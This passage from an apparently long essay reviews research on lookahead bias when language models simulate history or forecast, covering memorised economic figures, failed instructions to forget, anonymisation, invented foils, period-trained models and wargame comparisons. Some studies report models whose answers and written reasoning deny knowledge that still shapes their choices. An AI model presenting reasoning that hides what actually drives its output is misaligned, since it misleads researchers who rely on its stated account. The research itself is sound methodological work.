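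*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) was an early demonstration of this problem. It tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. The calls took place between September and November 2019, and the model was told to predict each firm's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time. Even with this instruction, 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, compared with 12.2% without it. The vaguer terms "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers, compared with 2.2% when the model predicted risks for 2019 from calls held in 2018.

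Their method relies on events that nobody could have predicted. They split an outcome Y into a part that depends on the information available beforehand, X, and an unpredictable remainder, ε:

Y = μ(X) + ε

A forecast made only from X cannot correlate with ε, so a correlation shows that the forecast used later information. They assume the winner of a US House election with a margin of 0.5% to 2% is essentially unpredictable. Given short biographies of the two candidates, Llama 2 picked the winner of such races 70% to 80% of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics. An entry edited after the election could reveal the result, so some of this leakage may have come from the biographies rather than the model's memory. The COVID-19 result doesn't have this weakness, because the calls took place before the pandemic.

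### Asking a model for past figures

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested memory more directly. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for economic figures by name and date alone, such as the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on a particular day. These questions contain no clues to the answer. The model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, was October 2023. The main questions covered January 1990 to September 2023, and a comparison set covered October 2023 to February 2025.

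The table gives the average error in percentage points and how often GPT-4o put the figure on the correct side of a fixed threshold, such as 4% for unemployment.

| US figure | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Correct side before | Correct side after | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 96% | 40% | 134 | 6 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 98% | 47% | 405 | 17 |
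| Unemployment | 0.03 | 0.26 | 99% | 53% | 405 | 17 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 | 99% | 29% | 405 | 17 |

The figures for the earlier period are strong evidence of memory even without the comparison. Official unemployment rates are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, so an average error of 0.03 over 405 months means that GPT-4o usually gave the exact figure, which cannot be deduced from the date.

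The drop in the threshold scores is less informative than it looks. US unemployment stayed between 3.7% and 4.3% throughout the later period, so a forecaster had to be accurate to a few tenths of a point to predict whether it would be above or below 4%. Over the previous three decades the rate was mostly far from 4%. The samples after the cutoff are also very small, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues acknowledge.

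In their S&P 500 results, the evidence of memory depends heavily on the measure. With no other information, GPT-4o missed the closing level by an average of 0.61% before the cutoff and 16.9% after it. When the prompt included the two previous days' closing levels, the errors were 0.50% before and 0.64% after. Yesterday's level is a good guess at today's, so the error in the level no longer reveals memory. The direction of the change still does, since GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after.

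GPT-4o could also infer dates from news headlines. Given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, without the date, it named the correct month and year for 90% of days before the cutoff and 21% of days after it. A model may be able to date a historical prompt in the same way if the prompt describes several real developments.

Language models recall prominent subjects more accurately. For share prices from 2014 to September 2023, the average error in recall was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. If this holds for other kinds of history, the outbreak of the First World War is close to the worst test case, because people have written so much about it.

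Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *Total Recall?*, a staff paper of the US Federal Reserve. The model recalled inflation and unemployment fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. They suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference from GPT-4o's near-perfect GDP recall. Another possible reason is that they asked for growth over a single quarter at an annual rate, which varies much more than the year-on-year growth that Lopez-Lira and colleagues used in at least some of their tests.

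Crane and colleagues also found that Claude's GDP figures mixed the first published estimate with later revisions, even when they asked for only one. A simulated finance minister could therefore act on figures that nobody had at the time, even if the minister never mentioned a future event.

### Telling a model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in every quarter from 1990 to 2023. The result depended on where they put the instruction. When it was only in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation, GPT-4o placed growth on the correct side of 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, with an average error of 0.05 points. When the instruction was in both the system prompt and the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of those 51 quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right. Putting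 it only in the question also produced many refusals.

The model still knew the figures it refused to give, since the other version of the prompt had drawn accurate figures for the same quarters from it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that outputs alone can never show what a model without the later knowledge would have answered. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a model may get a forecast wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it is imitating someone who does.

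Newer models have the same problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 after every model's cutoff. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. The instruction removed 91% of it for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make it especially difficult for models to simulate wars and elections as if they didn't know what happened.

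Reading the models' written reasoning did not help detect the problem. In the three models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning texts referred to nothing after the stated date. These models still had a larger advantage on the earlier questions than the other six (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score). A researcher who checks the log of a simulated war cabinet for anachronisms would miss this kind of leakage.

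*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, including Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2026) compares what models know with what they report knowing. It uses multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation in June 2023. Some versions list each possible value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. The accuracy scores exclude the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. They also adjust for Federal Reserve decisions, since "unchanged" is the correct answer in 78% of months. After these corrections, chance accuracy is about 27%.

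GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of these facts but marked only 38% as known. Among the facts it marked as unknown, it was still right 61% of the time. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if it were the end of the month before the event, the share of answers marked as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed. An LLM agent told that it is July 1914 may likewise speak as if it did not know what was coming, while its choices still reflect knowledge of the outcome.

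*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a way to detect this without relying on the model's own account. In one example, the prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, forbids the use of knowledge from after May 2002, supplies current growth, inflation and interest rates, and asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, forecast 5.0% and justified it with lessons from the 1990s. The actual rate a year later was 5.0%.

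One accurate forecast proves nothing, so Eliseev and Seleznev sample many forecasts. They then repeat the question with the same statistics but move the forecast date far beyond the model's release. A model that uses only the supplied statistics should produce the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. Researchers could test a historical simulation in the same way by changing only the year and keeping every profile and trigger the same, although a model might still recognise the events.

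### Hiding the names

Anonymisation is the other common defence. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of earnings calls and replaced the names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in 66% of calls from large firms, 41% from medium-sized and 31% from small. It recognised both the furniture company Ethan Allen and the exact quarter from a speech about production delays, order backlogs and "design centers". Sarkar and Vafa had earlier found that GPT-4 named 70% of firms when they removed only the firm's name and 61% when they also removed its products. Firms were easier to identify from longer excerpts.

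The subject of a very short masked text is much harder for a model to recognise. GPT-4o identified 7.5% of the largest tenth of companies from single masked headlines, hardly better than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the result is still more than five times the 1.4% expected from random guessing. But a single generic headline also contains little to forecast from. Similarly, a description of July 1914 that left out the geography, alliances and grievances would be hard to recognise but would leave little to simulate.

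Naming a party is also different from knowing what happened to it. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a month of masked headlines about one company, it named the company in 21% of cases for months before its training cutoff and 29% for months after. It can't have read about the later months, so it must have recognised those firms from general knowledge. Similarly, a model could recognise Britain and France in a masked description of an invented crisis.

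Masking changes more than the model's access to memory, so a change in score after masking is hard to interpret. Glasserman and Lin found that, within its training period, GPT-3.5 chose shares better from anonymised headlines than from the originals. They concluded that the model's general impressions of a company distracted it from the news, and that this effect outweighed any benefit from knowing the future. Masking can also lower scores by removing facts that a forecaster legitimately needs. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), masking names cut the share of true claims that one model accepted as true from 42% to 13%. The study therefore runs the same test on a model trained before the events. That model's loss from masking shows the effect of the missing information, and any further loss in the newer model is an estimate of the effect of memory.

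### Using invented items as a comparison

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied simulated survey respondents, who pose the same problem as simulated statesmen because the model may draw on information that the person it plays could not have. They asked for opinions, such as how likely someone is to buy a product. Opinions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't reveal whether such information has leaked in. They therefore compared each real item with a foil, an invented item that looks equally plausible. For the fibre supplement psyllium husk, for example, the foil was "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 candidate names, discarded 697 that at least one of the tested models identified as familiar, and drew 178 foils from the rest. Of the corresponding real items, 88 had a favourable record and 90 an unfavourable one.

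Five recent models from OpenAI and Google then played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated the items from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. The models seemed to comply. In a separate check, two of them were asked 96 times each whether they knew the real items, and neither ever answered yes.

The favourable real items nevertheless scored 0.324 points higher than their foils on average (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for each of the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their foils.

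For the unfavourable items, the average difference was only 0.077, and the interval included zero. This figure averages out two opposite effects. When the question asked directly about the known problem, such as how safe a household chemical is, the real items scored 0.359 points below their foils. When it asked about something less direct, such as buying from a company, they scored 0.438 points above. Lee and colleagues can't say what causes the reversal, because the kind of item and the form of the question changed together. They also made this split only after seeing the average, so it needs to be confirmed on new items.

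The effects are modest. A simulated expert who was free to use the model's knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones, about nine times the leak of 0.324. Some of the leak may come from the wording, because the real and invented names are not perfectly matched and a real name may sound better. Lee and colleagues had no ratings from people who did not know the items, so they can't say how far the simulated answers are from human ones. Still, the study shows that a model can give answers that deny all knowledge of an item and yet rate it differently from an invented equivalent.

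To use foils in a historical simulation, a researcher would write an invented crisis with comparable armies, alliances and grievances, and run it beside the real one under the same masking. This is harder than inventing a name for a supplement, because two crises differ in many ways that could affect the result. The researcher would therefore need several foils for each real event.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

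| Test | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the outcome directly | The model holds the outcome and could use it in a simulation | This wording did not bring it out, but another might |
| Ask the model to identify the masked event | The masking failed, and the model could reach what it knows about the event | The model did not name the event, but may still respond to parts of it |
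| Compare the real event with foils | The model treats the real event differently, because of memory, familiarity or imperfect matching | No average difference appeared, though opposite effects may have cancelled out |
| Compare accuracy before and after the cutoff | The model does better on events it could have read about, because of memory or because they were easier | Memory had no visible effect, or easier later events or a small sample hid it |

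None of these results directly shows that memory changed a particular run. Direct recall is the strongest evidence that a model knows the outcome, but the model may not use that knowledge, as GPT-3.5's masked WarAgent runs showed.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) tries to measure whether a model actually uses recalled training text in its forecasts. It estimates how likely each prompt is to have appeared in the training text, and checks whether forecasts are more accurate for the more likely prompts. This test requires many comparable cases, which a study of one war does not have.

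A model can fail the identification test and still be influenced by accounts of the event. This is the most tempting test for historians because it is easy to run and a failure seems reassuring. A model might not link "Country A" to Austria-Hungary when asked for a name, yet a royal assassination, a small defiant neighbour and two armed blocs may still make war the most probable continuation, because so many texts describe that sequence. This influence could come from accounts of 1914 even if the model never mentions the year. It is also hard to separate from legitimate general knowledge of how crises develop, which is the reason to use an LLM.

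Lopez-Lira and colleagues try to show that partial recognition of this kind occurs. They reduced headlines to anonymous one-sentence summaries, and GPT-4o still picked the right industry out of five for 62% of consumer companies, against 20% by chance. That figure is misleading because the model did worse than chance on technology, health and manufacturing, which suggests that it often guessed "consumer". Across all five groups it was right 25% of the time, while always choosing the catch-all category "other" would have been right 52% of the time. Qian and colleagues and Lee and colleagues provide much better evidence, since in both studies models' answers showed some sign of information that the models denied having.

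### Later events may be harder

Suppose a researcher asks an LLM to predict who won each of 400 strikes, half of which ended before its cutoff and half after. It gets 160 of the earlier strikes right (80%) and 130 of the later ones (65%). The drop of 15 points has two possible parts:

drop = M + D

M is how much memory adds to the LLM's accuracy on the earlier strikes, and D is how much harder the later strikes are for a model that remembers neither set. If D is zero, memory accounts for the whole 15-point drop. But suppose employers won 75% of the earlier strikes and 55% of the later ones. A rule that always predicts an employer win uses no memory, yet its accuracy falls by 20 points. The LLM beats this rule by 5 points on the earlier strikes and by 10 on the later ones, so its falling accuracy is no reason to suspect memory. If the later strikes were easier, however, the LLM could score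 80% on both sets even if memory raised its score on the earlier ones.

A small sample also makes the drop harder to measure. With 200 strikes in each set, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 24 points. With only 20 later strikes, 13 of them predicted correctly, the interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, which includes zero.

Li and colleagues estimated D with human forecasters, whose early predictions on Metaculus could not have used the outcomes. The humans scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the later questions were only slightly harder. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24 on the same two sets, a drop of 0.13. Subtracting D, which is about 0.01, leaves 0.12 as a reasonable estimate of M.

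They also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have read about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. The gap is therefore unlikely to have come from the difficulty of the questions or from DeepSeek being the better forecaster.

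Such comparisons also depend on knowing where a model's knowledge ends. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3, but Qian and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A researcher who trusted the official date would count more than two years of events as remembered when the model hardly knew them, and would underestimate the effect of memory on the events it did know.

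Few events have happened since the newest models' training cutoffs, which leaves little data for testing them without recall. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, had only 454 rows of data from after the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1. No such test is possible for 1914, because the training data of every model trained on modern text includes accounts of the First World War. Comparing a model's results before and after its cutoff can show that it relies on recall for recent events, but the size of that effect may differ for a war that has been written about for a century. Ruling out recall of the war would require a model trained only on text from before it.

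## Tests on material the model cannot have read

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date now exist, and researchers can test them on later events, whose outcomes are missing from the training data. Researchers can also question an ordinary model about events after its training cutoff, or compare its decisions with those of people who have just played a new wargame.

### Training a model on text up to a date

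He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, on 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text dated before 2000. They then added text one year at a time and saved a copy after each year, producing 26 versions of each model with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. An economist who wants a forecast for 2008 can therefore use the version that stops at 2007. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a similar series.

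He and colleagues used the models to predict the next day's share returns from news headlines. A trading strategy that always used the previous year's version of ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 4.80. The same strategy with Llama 3.1, whose training data covered the whole test period, reached 4.90. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and they conclude that knowledge of the future matters little for this task. Their conclusion is plausible for thousands of small daily price movements, but the result is little evidence about wars, which people write about far more.

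Historians need much earlier cutoffs. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare an ordinary language model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. They address this by leaving later text out of the training data. They report that their models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably, but the article gives no measurements.

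Other groups have since trained models on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen predicts that such models could become valuable research tools when people combine them to simulate debates and historical decisions.

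### How later text gets in

A model's cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on its documents. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from scanned books in Harvard's libraries, and the scans include later additions such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete these. They selected items by catalogue date, which is the year of printing for a book but can be the year the series began for a journal, so a journal founded in 1890 could bring in its volumes from the 1960s. They traced two of the model's answers to this error, one about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The first leak would matter a great deal in a simulation of July 1914, because Czecho-Slovakia was formed in the break-up of Austria-Hungary.

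Later text can also enter in a second stage of training. A freshly trained model only continues a text. To make it answer questions or play a part, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and replies, usually written by modern people or models. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, started from public collections of such pairs and had GPT-4.1 reject any that mentioned something unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept about 425,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 passed with the highest confidence. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may make mistakes and that some scanned documents may carry wrong dates.

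Luo and colleagues object to this kind of screening because modern phrasing and attitudes remain even when no modern fact does. In their own instruction-reply pairs, each reply may contain only words from a particular passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 instructions to fit the replies, and people reviewed them. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write instructions, which produced 287,860 more pairs.

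### How researchers look for leaks

He and colleagues tested ChronoBERT with a sentence about the president who took office after a given US election. For elections after their training periods, no version correctly named a first-term president, and the only correct answer was the 2020 version's choice of Trump for 2024, probably because he was a recent president. But the 1999 version also answered "Roosevelt" for 1992, when Bill Clinton won, although that election was well within its training period. If a model can't name a president from its training period, its failure to name later ones is weak evidence that no later text leaked into its training data.

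The same test is more convincing for the later chat models because they can recall more facts. They correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about major events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. Many of the earlier versions gave "Asian flu" instead of the coronavirus as the answer in a sentence about the global economy in 2020.

Luo and colleagues built a larger test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, which they took from Wikipedia timelines. First they measured how surprising each model found the description of an event and its year:

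surprise = −log₂(P) / B

The score is −log₂(P)/B, where P is the probability the model gives the text and B is the text's length in bytes. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ therefore scores 1.5. The period models' scores rose around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards, while those of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed flat. This shows that the cutoffs hold on average, but a few leaked events can go unnoticed in an average.

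They therefore also asked the models to explain each event, using 1,744 questions that a modern Google model had already answered correctly. The table shows how often the chat versions gave correct information that was not in the question. The last two columns show how accurately the versions without chat training answered school science questions and chose the most sensible of four endings to a short text.

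| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events explained | Later events explained | Science questions | Text endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 or earlier | 4 billion | – | – | 77.4% | 65.9% |

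TypewriterLM correctly explained 0.6% of the later events, about seven of 1,168. It also explained only 20.3% of the events from before its cutoff, so the 0.6% may understate how many later events had leaked into its training data. If leaked events were as easy to recall as the others, about 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3) would have leaked. The same calculation gives 1.5% for GPT-1900 and 1.7% for Talkie-1930. These estimates are rough because some correct explanations may be lucky guesses from the wording of the question, and an event mentioned in a single stray journal article is harder to recall than one covered in hundreds of books. Talkie-1930's higher count of leaks may mostly reflect better recall.

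### The cost in ability

Qwen3-4B, a modern model, is smaller than TypewriterLM but scores far higher on both tests of ability. Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern language. Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 of the text-ending questions in the style of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54% but remained clearly higher.

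The main reason is the small amount of training text. He and colleagues had an automatic judge compare their chat models with a Qwen model of similar size that had trained on about 31 times as much text. The judge preferred the 1999 version's answers 12.6% of the time and the 2024 version's 16.8%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Developers of modern models can collect more text, but the number of books written before 1913 is fixed.

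Even GPT-3.5 mostly produced nonsense in WarAgent. A model trained only on text from before the First World War would be much weaker and would probably do the same, and that failure would not be evidence about 1914. If it did simulate the outbreak of the war successfully, and a search for leaks in its training text found none, the result would be valuable evidence because the model couldn't have copied the outcome. Far too few medieval texts survive to train a model of this kind for medieval history.

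### Judging a period with no living witnesses

Researchers can ask living people whether a simulated voter of 2026 sounds right. Wilkens (2026) points out in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* that nobody alive can judge simulations of social life before about 1930, so they have to be tested against surviving documents.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each of its 866 questions specifies who is writing and when. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu's answer was that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer comes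 from a British colonial commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay, so a model can fail by taking the wrong side even if its language fits the period.

Two ways of scoring the models gave opposite results. The first compared the probability each model assigned to the real answer with the probabilities it assigned to the wrong ones. Talkie-1930 did best, with 39.5% correct on questions about missing passages, against 10.8% for the much larger modern model Qwen 2.5 72B. In the second, the models wrote their own answers, and Claude models compared these with real passages. On the questions that ask for a new passage in a given voice, Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where a real period answer averages 90. GPT-6 Astra's prose was also closer to the target date than Talkie-1930's, with an average error of 4 years against 12.6.

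Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about what they have learned of the past, rather than from models trained without later text. That may be right for chatbots, but in a simulation of 1914, the model that best imitates an Edwardian minister has also been trained on accounts of how the war ended, and its good style would make this problem harder to see. The modern models also tend towards caricature, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women.

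The test also measures writing, and a minister's published prose may be a poor guide to what he would decide in a closed meeting. Published texts come mostly from the educated and powerful, which is a smaller problem for simulating a cabinet than a village, where most people left no writing.

### Replaying the first months of 2026

Researchers can fairly test an ordinary model on events that happened after its training data ended. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. Its 330 questions, drawn from Al Jazeera news reports, concern events that none of the tested models could have read about. On each simulated day, an agent can search the news published so far, see the answers to questions already settled, and revise its forecasts. It has to think of the possible answers itself and can give probabilities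 for up to five of them.

The agents can't use the web or open files dated after the current simulated day. They search a fixed set of 7.36 million articles, each saved as it stood when an archive collected it, so they can't learn an outcome from a newspaper's later edits.

The best agent, GPT-5.5, gave the correct answer its highest probability on 25% of the questions. Goel and colleagues had removed easy questions, so this is not a success rate for news in general. They also scored the probabilities with a variant of the Brier score in which higher is better. For each question, it is

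1 − Σ (p(o) − c(o))²

where the sum covers every answer the agent named plus the true one, p(o) is the probability it gave answer o, and c(o) is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Saying nothing scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. Several agents scored below 0, so they would have done better by not answering.

Overconfidence can easily bring an agent's average score down to zero or below. If an agent names one answer per question, always with probability p, and is right in a fraction a of cases, its average score is 2ap − p². With a = 0.25, it scores 0.06 when p is 25%, exactly 0 when p is 50%, and −0.19 when p is 75%. GPT-5.5 gave at least 50% to its top answer in 27.4% of the cases it got wrong. Researchers could not detect the same overconfidence in a simulation of one past war, because the agents' favoured outcome either happens or doesn't.

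Goel and colleagues also wrote their own control program, which gives the agents forecasting advice and a structured memory. Agents that had scored below 0 without it scored above 0 with it. They developed the program on questions from May to August 2025, so the 2026 questions were held-out data. They also compared GPT-5.5 with the betting site Polymarket on some questions. The model was ahead of the market on the winner of the Super Bowl, followed it with a delay on Nepal's next prime minister, and did much worse on the Grammy awards.

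FutureSim's agents forecast events but don't act on the world. A good score would show that a model has a usable sense of how events develop, but not that it would behave like a government when playing one. Skill at forecasting the politics of 2026 from a vast supply of news also may not carry over to simulating a medieval court that waited weeks for a messenger. The test is still a useful check on a method, because if a system that reproduces 1914 can't forecast a recent crisis, memory becomes the more likely explanation for its success with 1914.

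The test also stops working as models' training cutoffs move later. Claude Fable 5.1 has a later cutoff, so the same 330 questions would test its memory. Goel and colleagues plan to keep replacing the questions.

### Why a date filter on web search isn't enough

Goel and colleagues decided against letting agents search the web with results limited to pages from before a certain date. This would have been simpler, but they found problems with the date filters of commercial search services. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that such filters fail because a search engine attaches one date to a page whose content may keep changing. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for Apple shares has an old date, but its table includes the latest prices. Similarly, a news article published before a match may later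 include the result.

Chai and colleagues measured how much unrestricted web search helps models on 61 forecasting questions that had already been settled. With unrestricted search, five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100. When another LLM read every search result and page and removed anything that contained later information or revealed the answer, the scores fell to between 23 and 35, a drop of 25 to 37 points depending on the model.

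Leakage may not account for the whole drop. The LLM that removes material has the correct answer, and Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes blocks early articles that only hint at that answer. If it blocks these but keeps early articles that pointed to other outcomes, the agents see evidence tilted against the truth. Web search is unsuitable for older events, since almost any page about July 1914 was written by someone who knew what followed. Simulated ministers would need a closed archive of documents from the time, with checked dates.

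### Comparing models with people in new wargames

When researchers run a new game with human players, they get answers that no book contains, and they can get many answers to the same question. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in an invented crisis set in 2026, in which small Chinese militia vessels surround American warships near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams decided when the ships were allowed to fire and how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had killed Chinese crew members by mistake, and the teams chose a response.

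GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating whole teams and their discussions. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. A small sample can hide a real difference, so these results don't establish that people and models agree. In the shorter conference version, which had 107 experts in 21 teams, there was no significant difference on 13 actions for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. More data should expose more differences if they are real, but the larger sample showed fewer, so some of the earlier differences may have been due to chance.

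The count also weights every action equally. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon fire automatically. It became more likely to fire when the briefing included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. After a restrained first move, the experts made an aggressive second move 65% of the time, GPT-4 73%, and the other two models about 85%.

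The largest differences were in how the teams reached their decisions. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices and more actions in total. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices. This is a serious problem for simulating 1914, because models like these could not test Mombauer's explanation of the war by replacing the leaders she blames with more cautious ones. WarAgent's agents did respond to changes in a country's policy, so models may follow a stated policy more readily than a described personality. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

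*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with American MBA students. The four scenarios covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

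Each choice had between three and six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a situation becomes more complex. Another possible explanation is that their printed prompt asks for both rounds in a single answer, so the models seem to have made their second choices without seeing the results of the first round, which the students had discussed. There also seems to have been only one group of students per role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

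The models mostly justified their choices by the need for stability, cooperation and lower tension, and seldom by the need to overpower a rival. Solopova and colleagues report this pattern only for the models, so it isn't clear whether the students argued differently. Such reasoning would still poorly fit the governments of July 1914, some of which wanted a war.

Comparison with human players can reveal faults that would affect any historical simulation, such as council members who agree too readily or who act the same whatever their character. It can't confirm that a simulation of the past is accurate, because the players are people of the 2020s who know they are in a game. If they played the July Crisis instead, they would, like the model, already know how it ended.

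## Counting the dead in the American Civil War and in Iraq

To check a simulation of history, researchers must keep later text away from the model and have an accurate record to compare its output with. A simulated war produces one death toll, and history books print another to compare it with. But in most wars nobody counted all the dead, so the printed number is an estimate based on incomplete lists and on assumptions about the people missing from them. Recent estimates of the toll of the American Civil War exceed the traditional one by 13% to 20%, and the two best-known surveys of violent deaths in Iraq after 2003 differ by a factor of four.

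### What the figures count

Military reports usually count every soldier a unit loses in fighting as a casualty, whether killed, wounded, captured or missing. Suppose a regiment has 40 men killed, 130 wounded, 25 captured and 15 missing in a battle. It has 210 casualties. If 20 of the wounded later die and five of the missing turn out to be dead, it has 65 battle deaths. If disease kills another 70 men that year, it has 135 deaths in service. A simulation that gives 210 battle deaths would match the casualty figure in the regiment's records but overstate battle deaths by a factor of about three.

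Excess deaths are deaths beyond those that would have occurred without the war. If one man in a hundred would have died that year anyway, the regiment's excess deaths are 135 − 8, or 127. For a whole country, excess deaths also include civilians who die because food runs out or hospitals close, and former soldiers who die of their wounds after the war.

### The traditional Civil War total

In the war of 1861–65, the Union, made up of the northern states and a few slave states that stayed loyal, fought the Confederacy, the southern slave states that had seceded. The usual death toll of about 620,000 adds 360,222 Union deaths to 258,000 Confederate ones. According to *A Census-Based Count of the Civil War Dead* (Hacker, 2011), the Union count stood at 279,689 a year after the war and rose by some 80,000 over the following decades, partly because widows and orphans supplied evidence of deaths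 when they applied for pensions.

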